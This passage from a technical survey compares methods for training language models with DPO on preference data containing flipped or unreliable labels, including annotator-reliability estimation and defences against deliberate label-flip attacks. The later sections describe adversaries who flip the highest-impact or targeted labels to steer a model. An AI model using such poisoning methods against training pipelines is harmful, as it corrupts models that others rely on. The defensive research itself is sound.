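The first experiment repeats the film-review task used to test rDPO. This task contains no near-ties or disagreement. The researchers flipped 10% to 40% of the training labels and ran each setting ten times.

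Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward at every flip rate, and its reward fell only slightly as the rate rose. It kept improving during training after the other methods had stopped. The size of its lead may depend on the set-up, since rDPO, when given the true flip rate, reached 0.99 at a 40% flip rate in the rDPO paper's version of this test.

The estimated flip rate was accurate up to a true rate of 20%, but above that it rose more slowly than the true rate. The table shows how γ affected the results at a true rate of 40%. Precision is the share of flagged labels that were flipped. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of all flips that the method caught.

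| γ | Average reward | Estimated flip rate | Precision | Flips caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

The default, γ = 2, gives the most precise list but misses 45% of the flips. Setting γ = 6 gives the highest reward and a nearly correct estimate. A developer who does not know the flip rate would have no obvious way to choose between the two values. The weak result at γ = 1 is consistent with the analysis above, because at that value the loss fits repeated flips as if they were preferences.

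A second test used a curated version of Anthropic-HH in which GPT-4 had rewritten poor responses. With up to 40% of the preference labels flipped, Hölder-DPO had the highest win rates for two small models and detected the flips almost perfectly. But detection is unusually easy on this dataset because GPT-4 wrote the responses that should win, so a model can spot most flips by learning to recognise GPT-4's writing.

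The researchers then moved to larger models and to OASST1, a collection of conversations in 35 languages. They flipped 40% of the training labels and measured win rates with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Dr. DPO came second with both models, as one might expect, since its loss also redescends. Hölder-DPO led it by about 2.5 points, without error bars. Under Hölder-DPO, the pull of strongly contradicted pairs vanishes faster, in proportion to e^(2m), compared with e^m for Dr. DPO at β′ = 1. Setting β′ to 0.5 would give Dr. DPO the same rate, but the comparison does not include that setting.

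### Cleaning the data and training again

The most useful finding may be that Hölder-DPO works better as a filter than as a final training method. Fujisawa and colleagues trained Phi-2 (2.8 billion parameters) on the original Anthropic-HH. They used the estimated flip rate to decide how many pairs to remove, dropped those with the lowest probability, and trained new models on the rest. Cleaning raised every method's win rate, and plain DPO and Dr. DPO on the cleaned data both beat Hölder-DPO on the original data.

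Running DPO on the filtered pairs makes sense if most of the worst labels are gone, because DPO gives the most weight to difficult pairs, which is desirable when the labels are right. Filtering also requires an additional training run, and its mistakes are permanent because the second model never trains on the removed pairs.

The published examples of removed pairs show how such mistakes can arise. In one, a user asks how to snort cocaine, and in another, where to hide a camera among someone's belongings. In each case, both responses help the user, and the annotator preferred the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues count these labels as flips because the more informative response is more helpful. But Anthropic-HH was also meant to teach harmlessness, and an annotator choosing the less harmful of two harmful answers would produce the same labels.

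Higher win rates after cleaning do not show that the removed pairs were mislabeled, because removing ambiguous pairs can help even if their labels are sincere. *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* proposes RAPPO, which drops the hardest and most ambiguous pairs from the DPO loss to address a different problem, a reference model poorly matched to the data. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, its helpfulness score was 34.8% higher than DPO's. A better test of Hölder-DPO's filter would be to show the removed pairs to several careful annotators and report how many labels they would reverse.

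### wDPO and other recent weights

wDPO first appeared in March 2026. Its name comes from winsorizing, a statistical technique that replaces values beyond a cut-off with the cut-off itself. Applied strictly to a loss, this would set the pull of every pair beyond the cut-off to zero, because a constant has no slope. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, a revised version under a new name, use a soft version that weakens the highest losses but preserves some gradient from hard examples. The cut-off adapts during training.

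A second mechanism starts after a warm-up period and mixes losses for a limited number of pairs whose labels conflict with the direction training has taken so far. If the mixture includes the loss for the reversed label, the mechanism works like cDPO applied only to those pairs. The warm-up lets the model learn common patterns before the mechanism starts selecting pairs.

The abstract reports improvements over DPO and related methods on PKU-SafeRLHF with four base models, especially when labels are deliberately flipped, with a win rate of up to 90.2% on that dataset. It does not claim a theorem. A wrong weight matters more on safety data, because a label that conflicts with the emerging direction may be a rare refusal that the model has yet to learn.

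Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, try to separate close calls from errors. Their method uses the margin to classify each pair as correct, flipped or tied, then keeps, reverses or softens the label accordingly. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. Separating ties is better than treating every low-probability label as a flip. But a margin near zero can mean that two responses are equally good or that the model hasn't learned the difference, and a strongly negative margin can still come from a sincere minority vote.

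RW-DPO, from Luo and colleagues, gives each pair a reliability weight between 0 and 1 and fits the weights together with the model. Pairs whose labels match the model's ranking keep a weight of exactly 1. For a reward that is linear in fixed features, they prove that the method can recover the direction of the preferences even if a fixed share of labels is flipped. It can also identify the flipped labels on pairs with large enough margins. The theorem requires a starting model that points in the correct direction, a condition that matters for every method that uses the model to judge the labels it is trained on.

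A developer can avoid that circularity by ignoring the fit. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, remove or weaken the pairs whose reversal would change the gradient most. For a log-linear policy, the size of that change depends only on how different the two responses' features are, so it is known before training and stays the same if an attacker flips the label. Early errors in the fit therefore can't affect which pairs the method removes or weakens. But the method doesn't identify wrong labels, so it removes or weakens the most informative comparisons whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

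## Estimating how reliable each label and annotator is

Reweighting methods weight each label by how well the model fits it, so they can discount correct labels when the model is wrong. A record of who gave each label provides further evidence, because a surprising label deserves more trust if its annotator is usually right. But the correct labels are unknown, so a method has to estimate the true preferences and the error rates together. RE-PO does this with one error rate per annotator, while FA-DPO uses features of each pair to estimate the chance that its label was flipped.

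### Error rates without an answer key

The idea goes back to 1979, when the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate error rates in patient records. They treated the true label of each item as hidden and used several people's answers to estimate how often each person errs.

Three annotators are enough to show how this is possible. Let η be an annotator's reliability, the chance that a label from that person is right. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

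2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2η₁ − 1)(2η₂ − 1).

Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2η₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so η₁, the probability that annotator 1 is right, is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for annotators 2 and 3. Reliabilities of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so we also have to assume that the annotators are right more often than not.

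The independence assumption matters more. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 share a bias and always give the same label, which is right 70% of the time, while annotator 3 works independently and is right 90% of the time. The formula then estimates the accuracy of annotators 1 and 2 at 100% and that of annotator 3, the best of the three, at 66%.

Real datasets have many annotators who each see different pairs, so researchers estimate the error rates with expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current error rates to compute the probability of each possible true label, and the maximization step uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. For example, if an annotator with 90% reliability prefers A and two with 60% reliability prefer B, the expectation step gives A an 80% chance of being the true label. Each round makes the recorded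 labels at least as probable as before, but EM can converge to a solution that isn't the best one.

### One round of RE-PO

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so there is no other label to compare it with. Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization (*RE-PO*; Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICLR 2026, instead checks each label against the language model being trained.

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference, before any labelling error, and η the annotator's reliability. RE-PO repeats three steps:

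1. Compute the probability that each label is correct, w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].
2. Train the model on both orderings of the pair, with weight w on the recorded one and 1 − w on the reverse.
3. Set each annotator's reliability to the average w of that person's labels.

Suppose an annotator who is right 80% of the time gives a label to which the model assigns a probability of 0.2. The label is correct with probability

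w = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5.

The odds that the label is correct are 4 to 1 based on the annotator's record and 1 to 4 based on the model (p = 0.2), so the two cancel and the combined probability is w = 0.5. Using w as a soft label in the DPO loss gives the pair a gradient weight of w − p = 0.3, compared with 1 − p = 0.8 under standard DPO, which treats the label as correct.

If the annotator's four other labels have model probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their values of w are 0.97, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.90. The average over all five labels is 0.86, so the estimated reliability rises from 80% to 86%, and the next round gives this annotator's labels slightly more weight.

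In practice, RE-PO updates reliability after each training batch and moves it only a tenth of the way towards the batch average. At the start of a DPO run every p is 0.5, so w equals η for every label. The reliabilities therefore keep their initial values until training moves p away from 0.5, and until then RE-PO behaves like label smoothing.

RE-PO recomputes w for every batch, so its gradient equals that of the loss −log[ησ(m) + (1 − η)σ(−m)]. UDPO uses the same loss with a flip rate of 1 − η, so RE-PO amounts to UDPO with a separate, learned flip rate for each annotator.

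### What the reliability theorem assumes

Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values from any start strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem requires that

- the model already gives the correct probability for every preference before labelling errors;
- these probabilities are not all one half; and
- each update averages over unlimited data from the annotator.

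The proof shows that, with the model fixed, the likelihood of the labels has a single peak as a function of η, and that the update moves η towards that peak. This is the easier half of the problem, because RE-PO also has to learn the true preferences, which we don't know in advance.

When the model and the reliability are both unknown, the estimates can depend on where the loop starts. Suppose 82% of labels favour A over B, the comparison has its own margin, and all the labels are treated as coming from one annotator. Running full EM steps from a margin of zero gives the following results.

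| Starting reliability | Final reliability | Final preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 89% |
| 90% | 94% | 87% |
| 99% | 99% | 83% |

All three solutions reproduce the 82% before rounding, so more labels on this comparison would not help distinguish them. Any of them could be correct, or the annotators could be perfect and the true preference 82%.

Adding annotators gives RE-PO limited help, because it treats every label as a separate draw and ignores whether annotators agree on the same pair. The chance of a label for A depends only on the product (2η − 1)(2p − 1), where η is the annotator's reliability and p is the probability of truly preferring A. We can therefore infer from the labels that one annotator is more reliable than another, but we can't distinguish careful annotators with weak preferences from careless annotators with strong ones. Near-unanimous pairs can narrow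 the range of possible reliabilities, as can a reward function that links different pairs.

The results on MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, fit this analysis. When Cao and colleagues raised the starting reliability from 0.80 to 0.99, most annotators' final estimates moved closer to 1. A tail of annotators with low estimates remained at every setting, so the estimates seem more trustworthy for comparing annotators than as absolute values.

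A model that is already wrong can reverse the estimates, making reliable annotators look unreliable and vice versa. Suppose everyone truly prefers A in each pair, an annotator says so 90% of the time, and the model gives A only a 10% chance. If the model stays fixed at these values, the annotator's estimated reliability falls towards zero. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that RE-PO might fail with a badly misaligned starting model, but note that they start from strong instruction-tuned models. This is limited reassurance for the DPO version, because its margins measure change from the reference model and so normally start at zero however good that model is.

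Small samples also make reliability estimates imprecise. With 100 labels whose correctness we could check, the estimate for an annotator with 90% reliability would typically be off by about 3 percentage points. RE-PO has to infer correctness from the model's probabilities. If every pair has a reward difference of 1, this takes about 11 times as many labels for the same precision, even with a perfect model. MultiPref averages about 184 labels per annotator, so the typical error would be about 7 points under the same assumptions.

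Updating by batch makes the estimate depend even more on recent labels. Each update moves it a tenth of the way toward the new batch's value, so it is about as noisy as an average over 19 batches, which may contain only 19 labels from one person. The estimate for an annotator with five labels stays close to its starting value, whatever those labels were.

### RE-PO's results

Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to DPO and three other preference losses. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of responses to prompts from UltraFeedback. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judge compares each response with a reference answer. The rates are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

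| Loss | Mistral, standard | Mistral, with RE-PO | Llama, standard | Llama, with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 40.1% |

RE-PO improved all eight results, although label smoothing did better for CPO on Mistral and SimPO on Llama. These experiments don't test whether modelling annotators helps, because the datasets don't identify the annotators. The researchers treated all labels as coming from one virtual annotator, so RE-PO with DPO was UDPO with a learned flip rate.

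In the IPO row, the loss also changes. RE-PO converts any loss into a probability by comparing its values for the two orderings of a pair. With IPO's squared error, the squared terms cancel and leave an ordinary logistic model with a different scale, so RE-PO with IPO is a version of RE-PO with DPO. Some of its gain may therefore come from dropping the squared error. Cao and colleagues note that the converted objective can differ from the original for losses of this kind.

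The largest gain, 7 points for DPO on Mistral, depends on the chosen starting reliability and update speed. The researchers tried seven alternatives to these settings. Six gave win rates between 30.1% and 31.4%, and the seventh gave 33.4%. All seven beat DPO's 28.5%, but without tuning, a developer could more reasonably expect a gain of two or three points.

On MultiPref, which does identify its annotators, RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama. The gains were similar with a different judge model. The MultiPref comparison includes only DPO and the full method, with no run that assigns all annotators one shared reliability, so it doesn't show how much the annotator identities contributed.

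The researchers also checked the reliability estimates directly. They made copies of UltraFeedback for one or two simulated annotators, randomly flipped some labels, and treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth. The estimates from a small Qwen model closely matched the true reliabilities. But each simulated annotator labelled a whole dataset and the added errors were random, so the test provides little evidence about how well the method works for people with few labels or shared biases.

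Two published examples suggest that RE-PO can find real labelling mistakes. In one, the prompt asked for a single category number. Both responses gave the right number, but the one labelled better then invented and answered a series of unrelated questions. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that the label was correct.

### FA-DPO: when some pairs are easier to mislabel

An annotator's reliability can vary from pair to pair. Someone who judges short answers well may lose track when comparing two long essays. FA-DPO (Flipping-Aware DPO), which Xu and colleagues presented at AAAI in 2026, ignores who gave the label and estimates a flip chance ε for each pair. Its loss is

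−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)],

the same as UDPO's, except that ε now depends on the pair. If ε is 0.2 and the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.2, the pull is 0.3, exactly as in the RE-PO example. At ε = 0.5 the pull is zero, because the label carries no information. Above 0.5 the pull changes sign and FA-DPO trains towards the reverse of the label.

A logistic regression predicts ε from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their implicit rewards. For each of these, it uses the average and absolute difference between the two responses' values. None of the features depends on which response won, so the regression can't simply memorise the labels.

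Training starts with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the flip model and the language model, holding the other fixed. In the flip model's update, each pair's contribution raises its estimated flip chance if the language model gives the recorded label a probability below 50%, and lowers it if the probability is above 50%. The flip model is a regression with only a handful of parameters, so it can't adjust to each pair separately. It learns which kinds of pair tend to have labels that the language model contradicts.

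Xu and colleagues prove two results. First, with unlimited data, the loss has the same optimum as DPO on clean labels if ε is exactly right for every pair and never equals 0.5. Second, gradient descent quickly finds the correct flip model if the language model already predicts the clean preferences. The second result also requires bounded features that vary in every direction, and its proof excludes preferences arbitrarily close to 50–50. Each theorem assumes what the other is supposed to provide, so together they don't show that alternating between the two models recovers the truth.

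The ambiguity between flips and weak preferences therefore remains. Suppose everyone labels sincerely, and 90% agree about pairs of short answers but 70% agree about pairs of long ones. The same labels would fit a true preference of 90% everywhere and a 25% chance of a flip on the long pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that length and level of detail were the most common reasons for disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so a flip model built on length could treat many of those differences in taste as errors.

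### FA-DPO's results

The main experiments used UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic-HH. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the model ranks correctly, and the win rate is measured against the model before preference training.

| Data and model | Flips | DPO: accuracy, win rate | FA-DPO: accuracy, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | 0% | 68.2%, 67.0% | 73.1%, 66.9% |
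| UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | 40% | 51.9%, 64.4% | 70.8%, 69.8% |
| HH_Golden, Pythia-1B | 0% | 98.9%, 87.0% | 99.6%, 88.7% |
| HH_Golden, Pythia-1B | 40% | 58.6%, 26.9% | 98.8%, 78.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 65.0%, 56.1% | 78.9%, 68.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | 40% | 62.1%, 35.4% | 78.5%, 59.0% |

FA-DPO's accuracy barely drops at a 40% flip rate, partly because of how the test was designed. Xu and colleagues generated the flips with a logistic model of the same kind as FA-DPO's own. They flipped every pair whose flip chance exceeded 0.8, instead of flipping each pair at random according to its own flip chance. All the labels in the affected kinds of pair are therefore reversed, so a method that can identify those pairs can restore the original labels. The researchers limited FA-DPO to length features in these tests to create a mismatch with the true flip model, but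 the flip chances it learned still had a correlation of 0.935 with the true ones.

Natural errors are a harder test because no one chose their pattern to suit the method. On UltraFeedback without added label flips, FA-DPO was 5 points more accurate than DPO, but its win rate was almost the same.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the warm-up, the initial stage of training. On HH_Golden with 20% of labels flipped, one schedule reached 98.4% accuracy with the warm-up and 77.0% without it. A flip model that learns from a language model that can't yet rank responses usefully can start by identifying the wrong pairs as flipped.

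### Several votes per pair

The original Dawid–Skene approach suits datasets with several votes on each pair. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in its RGPO method. RGPO gives each annotator a table of their chances of voting for A, B or a tie, given each possible true answer. The table can capture habits that would be lost in a single number, such as voting for a tie to avoid choosing. RGPO estimates the tables from the votes alone, before training starts, so a bad language model can't distort them.

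RGPO then drops pairs whose most probable true answer is a tie and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. The weighting is mild, with an even split getting 0.50 and a unanimous vote 0.88 at the setting used for the reported DPO results.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref, RGPO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the win rate rose from 50.8% to 52.0%, but the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, fell by about a point. Some of the gain may come from removing contested pairs. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under an unweighted vote. For Llama, removing the pairs with the lowest stated confidence produced about half the gain on Arena-Hard and a smaller share on AlpacaEval 2.

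The estimates for people with few labels were unstable. Huang and colleagues found a tail of MultiPref annotators with reliability below 0.4 and attributed the low scores mainly to too few labels. A developer who dismissed the lowest-rated annotators could therefore lose people who had simply done little work so far.

HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each vote, so RGPO treats the first vote on every pair as one annotator's, the second as another's, and so on. The estimated reliabilities ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, which suggests that reliability varies by vote position, but they don't measure how reliable individual annotators are. Later positions exist only for pairs with more votes, and those pairs could be harder to judge, which might explain some of the variation.

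Treating all annotators as equally reliable can also misjudge individual labels. Suppose half the labels come from an annotator with 95% reliability and half from one with 55%, and the model gives a label a probability of 0.2. The label is 83% likely to be correct if it came from the more reliable annotator and 23% if it came from the other. A method that uses only the average reliability of 75% estimates 43% in both cases.

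### Finding careless users

Chatbot companies also collect preferences by sometimes showing users two responses and letting them click on one. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's response more often, while someone clicking at random will choose each half the time. Their EM algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from these choices, without using the text of the responses.

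This runs into the same ambiguity as RE-PO. If a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, the user may be fully attentive and that model better 60% of the time, or the model may always be better and the user attentive only 20% of the time, guessing otherwise. To resolve this, Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen comparisons to measure how often the stronger model wins. They prove that the estimated distribution of attentiveness converges to the truth as the number of users and the number of labels from each grow without limit, provided this win rate is known and the same for all users.

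The experiments simulated 400 users with 50 labels each, using a reward model for the attentive user's choices. Keeping the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness raised DPO's win rate by 1 to 6 points. Filtering did not help when both responses came from the same model, because attentive and inattentive users then have the same choice rate.

### Unreliable, or just different?

All these methods assume that each pair has one underlying preference, or one probability of a preference, that applies to everyone, so an annotator with different values looks like one who makes mistakes. An annotator who shares the majority's taste but slips on 30% of pairs gets a reliability of about 70%, and so does one who never slips but sincerely disagrees with the majority on 30%. When the model gives a label a probability of 0.2, RE-PO estimates a 37% chance that the label is correct if it came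 from either of these annotators, compared with 83% if it came from an annotator with 95% reliability. The dissenter's labels also count for less on the 70% of pairs where they match the majority's. In the system that Cai and Li propose, a user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive.

Ignoring differences in values can also harm training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes reward models trained on carefully curated preferences, reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach the models misleading cues such as text format. Recording what each preference was about helped the developers avoid such conflicts.

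Agreement among the low-rated annotators can help distinguish careless annotators from those with different values. Two people who share the majority's taste but independently mislabel 30% of pairs agree 58% of the time, while two dissenters with the same values agree every time. But this check requires many pairs that both people have labelled. If MultiPref's comparisons were spread evenly over its annotators, any two annotators would share only two or three. A developer would have to group annotators first, or plan the overlap before collecting labels.

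Dissenters who agree perfectly with each other may share a bias rather than values that differ from the majority's. People who all fall for a confident tone will agree with each other as consistently as people who all want shorter answers. Showing annotators the case for the other response, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-4's judgements, may help distinguish the two. Someone who overlooked a factual error may then change the label, while someone who wants a shorter answer probably won't.

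## Guarantees against the worst case

The methods so far all make assumptions about how labels go wrong, such as random flips at a fixed rate or errors that depend on the annotator. Worst-case methods assume only a limit on how much can go wrong, and their guarantees hold for every possible corruption within that limit. But a limit loose enough to cover the real errors often allows much worse ones too, and protecting against those can make the model learn less from correct labels.

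### Training on the worst nearby data

Distributionally robust optimization minimises the loss on the worst data distribution within a distance ρ of the observed one. If the clean data lie within that distance, the loss on them can't exceed the worst-case loss.

Training against the worst case can increase the influence of flipped labels. When the distance is the KL divergence, the worst-case distribution weights each pair in proportion to e^(loss/τ), where a larger ρ means a smaller temperature τ. High-loss pairs therefore get the most weight, and pairs with flipped labels have high losses once the model has learned the correct preference. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped, the model scores the better response higher by 2 in every pair, and τ = 1. The flipped pairs then get 45% of the weight and contribute 86% of the total gradient magnitude, compared with 45% of the gradient magnitude under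 DPO.

With unlimited data and a separate margin for each comparison, training settles at

m = [τ / (τ + 1)] · ln[p / (1 − p)],

where p is the share of labels for A. At τ = 1, the model learns half of DPO's margin, so it predicts 75% when 90% of labels favour A.

Choosing a smaller ρ doesn't solve this. If everyone prefers A and 10% of labels are flipped, the KL divergence of the clean data from the observed data is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. A set with that radius also contains data with 26% of labels flipped, and training optimizes for those data instead of the clean data.

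*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) defines KLDPO, a version of DPO that uses KL divergence, and WDPO, which uses the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance measures how far data points must move to turn one distribution into another, so the worst case can include responses that are not in the dataset. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses total variation, which limits the share of probability that can shift between examples. On a finite dataset, the worst case moves a share ρ of the total weight from the best-fitted pairs to the pair with the highest loss, which could easily be one with a flipped label.

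Worst-case training makes more sense when the population may change after training. A high-loss pair deserves extra weight if it comes from a group that is rare in training but common among future users. Because worst-case training gives extra weight to high-loss pairs in general, it protects sincere minority labels but also amplifies wrong ones. Dr. DPO gives high-loss pairs less weight, which reduces the influence of both.

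### DPO-PRO varies only the preferences

In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can control which prompts and responses they collect but can't remove the uncertainty in people's preferences. Their method, DPO-PRO, therefore keeps every pair at its original weight and varies only the probability that one response is preferred.

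It needs a soft score q for each pair, an estimate of the probability that people prefer the first response. This could be the share of several votes, or a probability from an AI judge or reward model. The set contains every probability p between 0 and 1 that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q).

For q = 90% and ρ = 0.1, p can be anything from 80.5% to 99.5%. The worst p is always the end of the range that contradicts the model most. Since the losses for the two possible labels differ by exactly m, shifting the probability by c adds c|m| to the loss. The DPO-PRO loss is therefore

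DPO loss + c|m|, where c = √(ρq(1 − q)),

with c reduced if necessary to keep p between 0 and 1. This formula is exact, whereas KLDPO and WDPO rely on approximations in practice. The penalty has almost no computational cost.

The penalty discourages confident predictions, most strongly when q is near one half. If each comparison has its own margin and q is above one half, the model predicts q − c or one half, whichever is larger.

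| Soft score q | Prediction, ρ = 0.008 | Prediction, ρ = 0.03 | Prediction, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 52% | 50% |
| 75% | 71% | 68% | 61% |
| 90% | 87% | 85% | 81% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% |

At ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO treats every score between 35% and 65% as a tie. It can't distinguish between scores caused by flipped labels, closely matched responses or a divided population, but it handles all three cautiously. Given a 60% majority, R3M and Hölder-DPO would instead push the model's preference towards certainty.

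DPO-PRO doesn't correct flipped labels. If the true preference is 90% and a 10% flip rate lowers q to 82%, DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 predicts 70%, which is further from the truth than DPO's 82%. The guarantee still holds because the set around 82% includes 90%, but it only limits the loss. At a 30% flip rate with the same ρ, the set includes the true preference only if that preference is between about 24% and 76%.

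DPO-PRO gives no protection on datasets with one label per pair, because q is then 0 or 1, c is zero and the method becomes ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues point this out in their earlier paper on the method and suggest smoothing the labels first if a developer wants extra robustness.

### DPO-PRO's results

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small language model, on UltraFeedback. A reward model supplied the true preferences, and the researchers flipped them at a rate of 30% or 60%. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's response over the dataset's chosen response.

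| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO led only at 60% flips, where most of the preference signal points the wrong way and a method can win by learning less. At that level, every soft score lies between 40% and 60%, so DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 treats every pair as a tie and its optimum is the reference model. The comparison doesn't include the model before preference training, which might have done just as well. At 30% flips, all three versions of DPO-PRO did worse than DPO, both in this comparison and on the average score from the reward model.

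The second task used data from ARMMAN, a nonprofit that runs a phone-based health programme for mothers in India. In the simulation, health workers could make 210 calls a week to 2,100 mothers. The language model had to turn an instruction such as "prioritise young mothers with low incomes" into a formula for allocating the calls. GPT-4o mini compared each pair of formulas ten times to produce a soft score.

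On human-designed formulas, DPO-PRO scored between 5,531 and 5,797 at its four settings, compared with 5,465 for DPO and 5,480 for Dr. DPO. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO-PRO scored 5,791 to 5,905, and the other two scored about 5,700. DPO-PRO beat both other methods in each case, but all three scored higher with the added noise. Kim and colleagues suggest that the original labels were already noisy and that extra noise can prevent overfitting. A larger model that had no preference training, but revised its formulas after simulating their effects, scored 6,073.

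In the earlier paper, on the same task with Llama 3 8B, DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% without flipped labels to 63.9% with 30% flipped, while DPO's fell from 55.0% to 45.0%. The theory does not predict a 29-point gain from corrupting the labels. Neither paper reports error bars, so the health results are weak evidence of robustness.

### A budget of deliberate flips

An attacker who can reverse a limited number of labels will choose the ones that do the most damage. Yang and colleagues designed Trim-K Robust-DPO to give a guarantee against any choice of up to K flipped labels among N pairs, even if the attacker knows the defence.

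The method relies on a simple property of the DPO loss:

1. A pair with margin m has loss ℓ(m), and flipping its label changes the loss to ℓ(−m).
2. The difference is ℓ(−m) − ℓ(m) = m, so the flip changes the gradient by the gradient of m.
3. For a log-linear policy, m = β(θ · v − b), where θ contains the parameters, v is the difference between the two responses' features and b comes from the reference model.
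4. The gradient of m is therefore βv, which doesn't depend on θ.

The pair's impact score is the size of this change, s = β‖v‖, and an attacker can't alter it by flipping the label. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient of Trim-K on attacked data differs from the gradient of DPO on clean data by at most

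(cost of removing clean pairs) + K · s₍K+1₎ / (N − K).

The first term is the change that trimming would cause even without an attack. The second is the most damage that flipped comparisons among the remaining pairs can do, where s₍K+1₎ is the highest score among those pairs.

Computing the first term exactly would require the clean labels, so the paper bounds it by (K · s₍K+1₎ + sum of the K highest scores) / N. This makes the total bound worse than the one for plain DPO. Under plain DPO, K flips can change the average gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N, and the Trim-K bound adds two more terms to that amount. For example, if ten pairs out of 100 have a score of 2, the rest have a score of 1, and K is 10, the bound is 0.20 for plain DPO and 0.41 for Trim-K. Trimming can still help when the removed pairs are similar to the rest, because the error from removing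 them is then much smaller than the bound. But the theorem doesn't show that trimming helps, and Yang and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't rank methods.

Turning the gradient bound into a guarantee about the trained policy requires assuming that the parameters stay within a bounded region and that the features vary in every direction the training uses. The attack can then move the parameters by at most the gradient bound divided by the curvature of the loss, however long training runs. This limit is loose when the curvature is low. Adding a penalty for moving away from the reference parameters raises the curvature, but it also pulls the model away from the solution DPO would reach on clean data.

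### Trim-K in experiments

The main test used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset built from Reddit. A frozen text encoder turned each response into 384 numbers, and training adjusted only one weight per number, so the log-linear theory applies. The researchers flipped 30% of labels in three ways: at random, on the highest-impact pairs, or to steer the model towards a chosen target. The table shows the KL divergence from a DPO policy trained on clean data, where lower is better.

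| Method | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trim-K achieved its best result against an attack on exactly the pairs it removes. Against targeted flips, it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, reducing their share of the training data from 30% to about 25%. It also removed many informative clean pairs, and the result was worse than with no defence.

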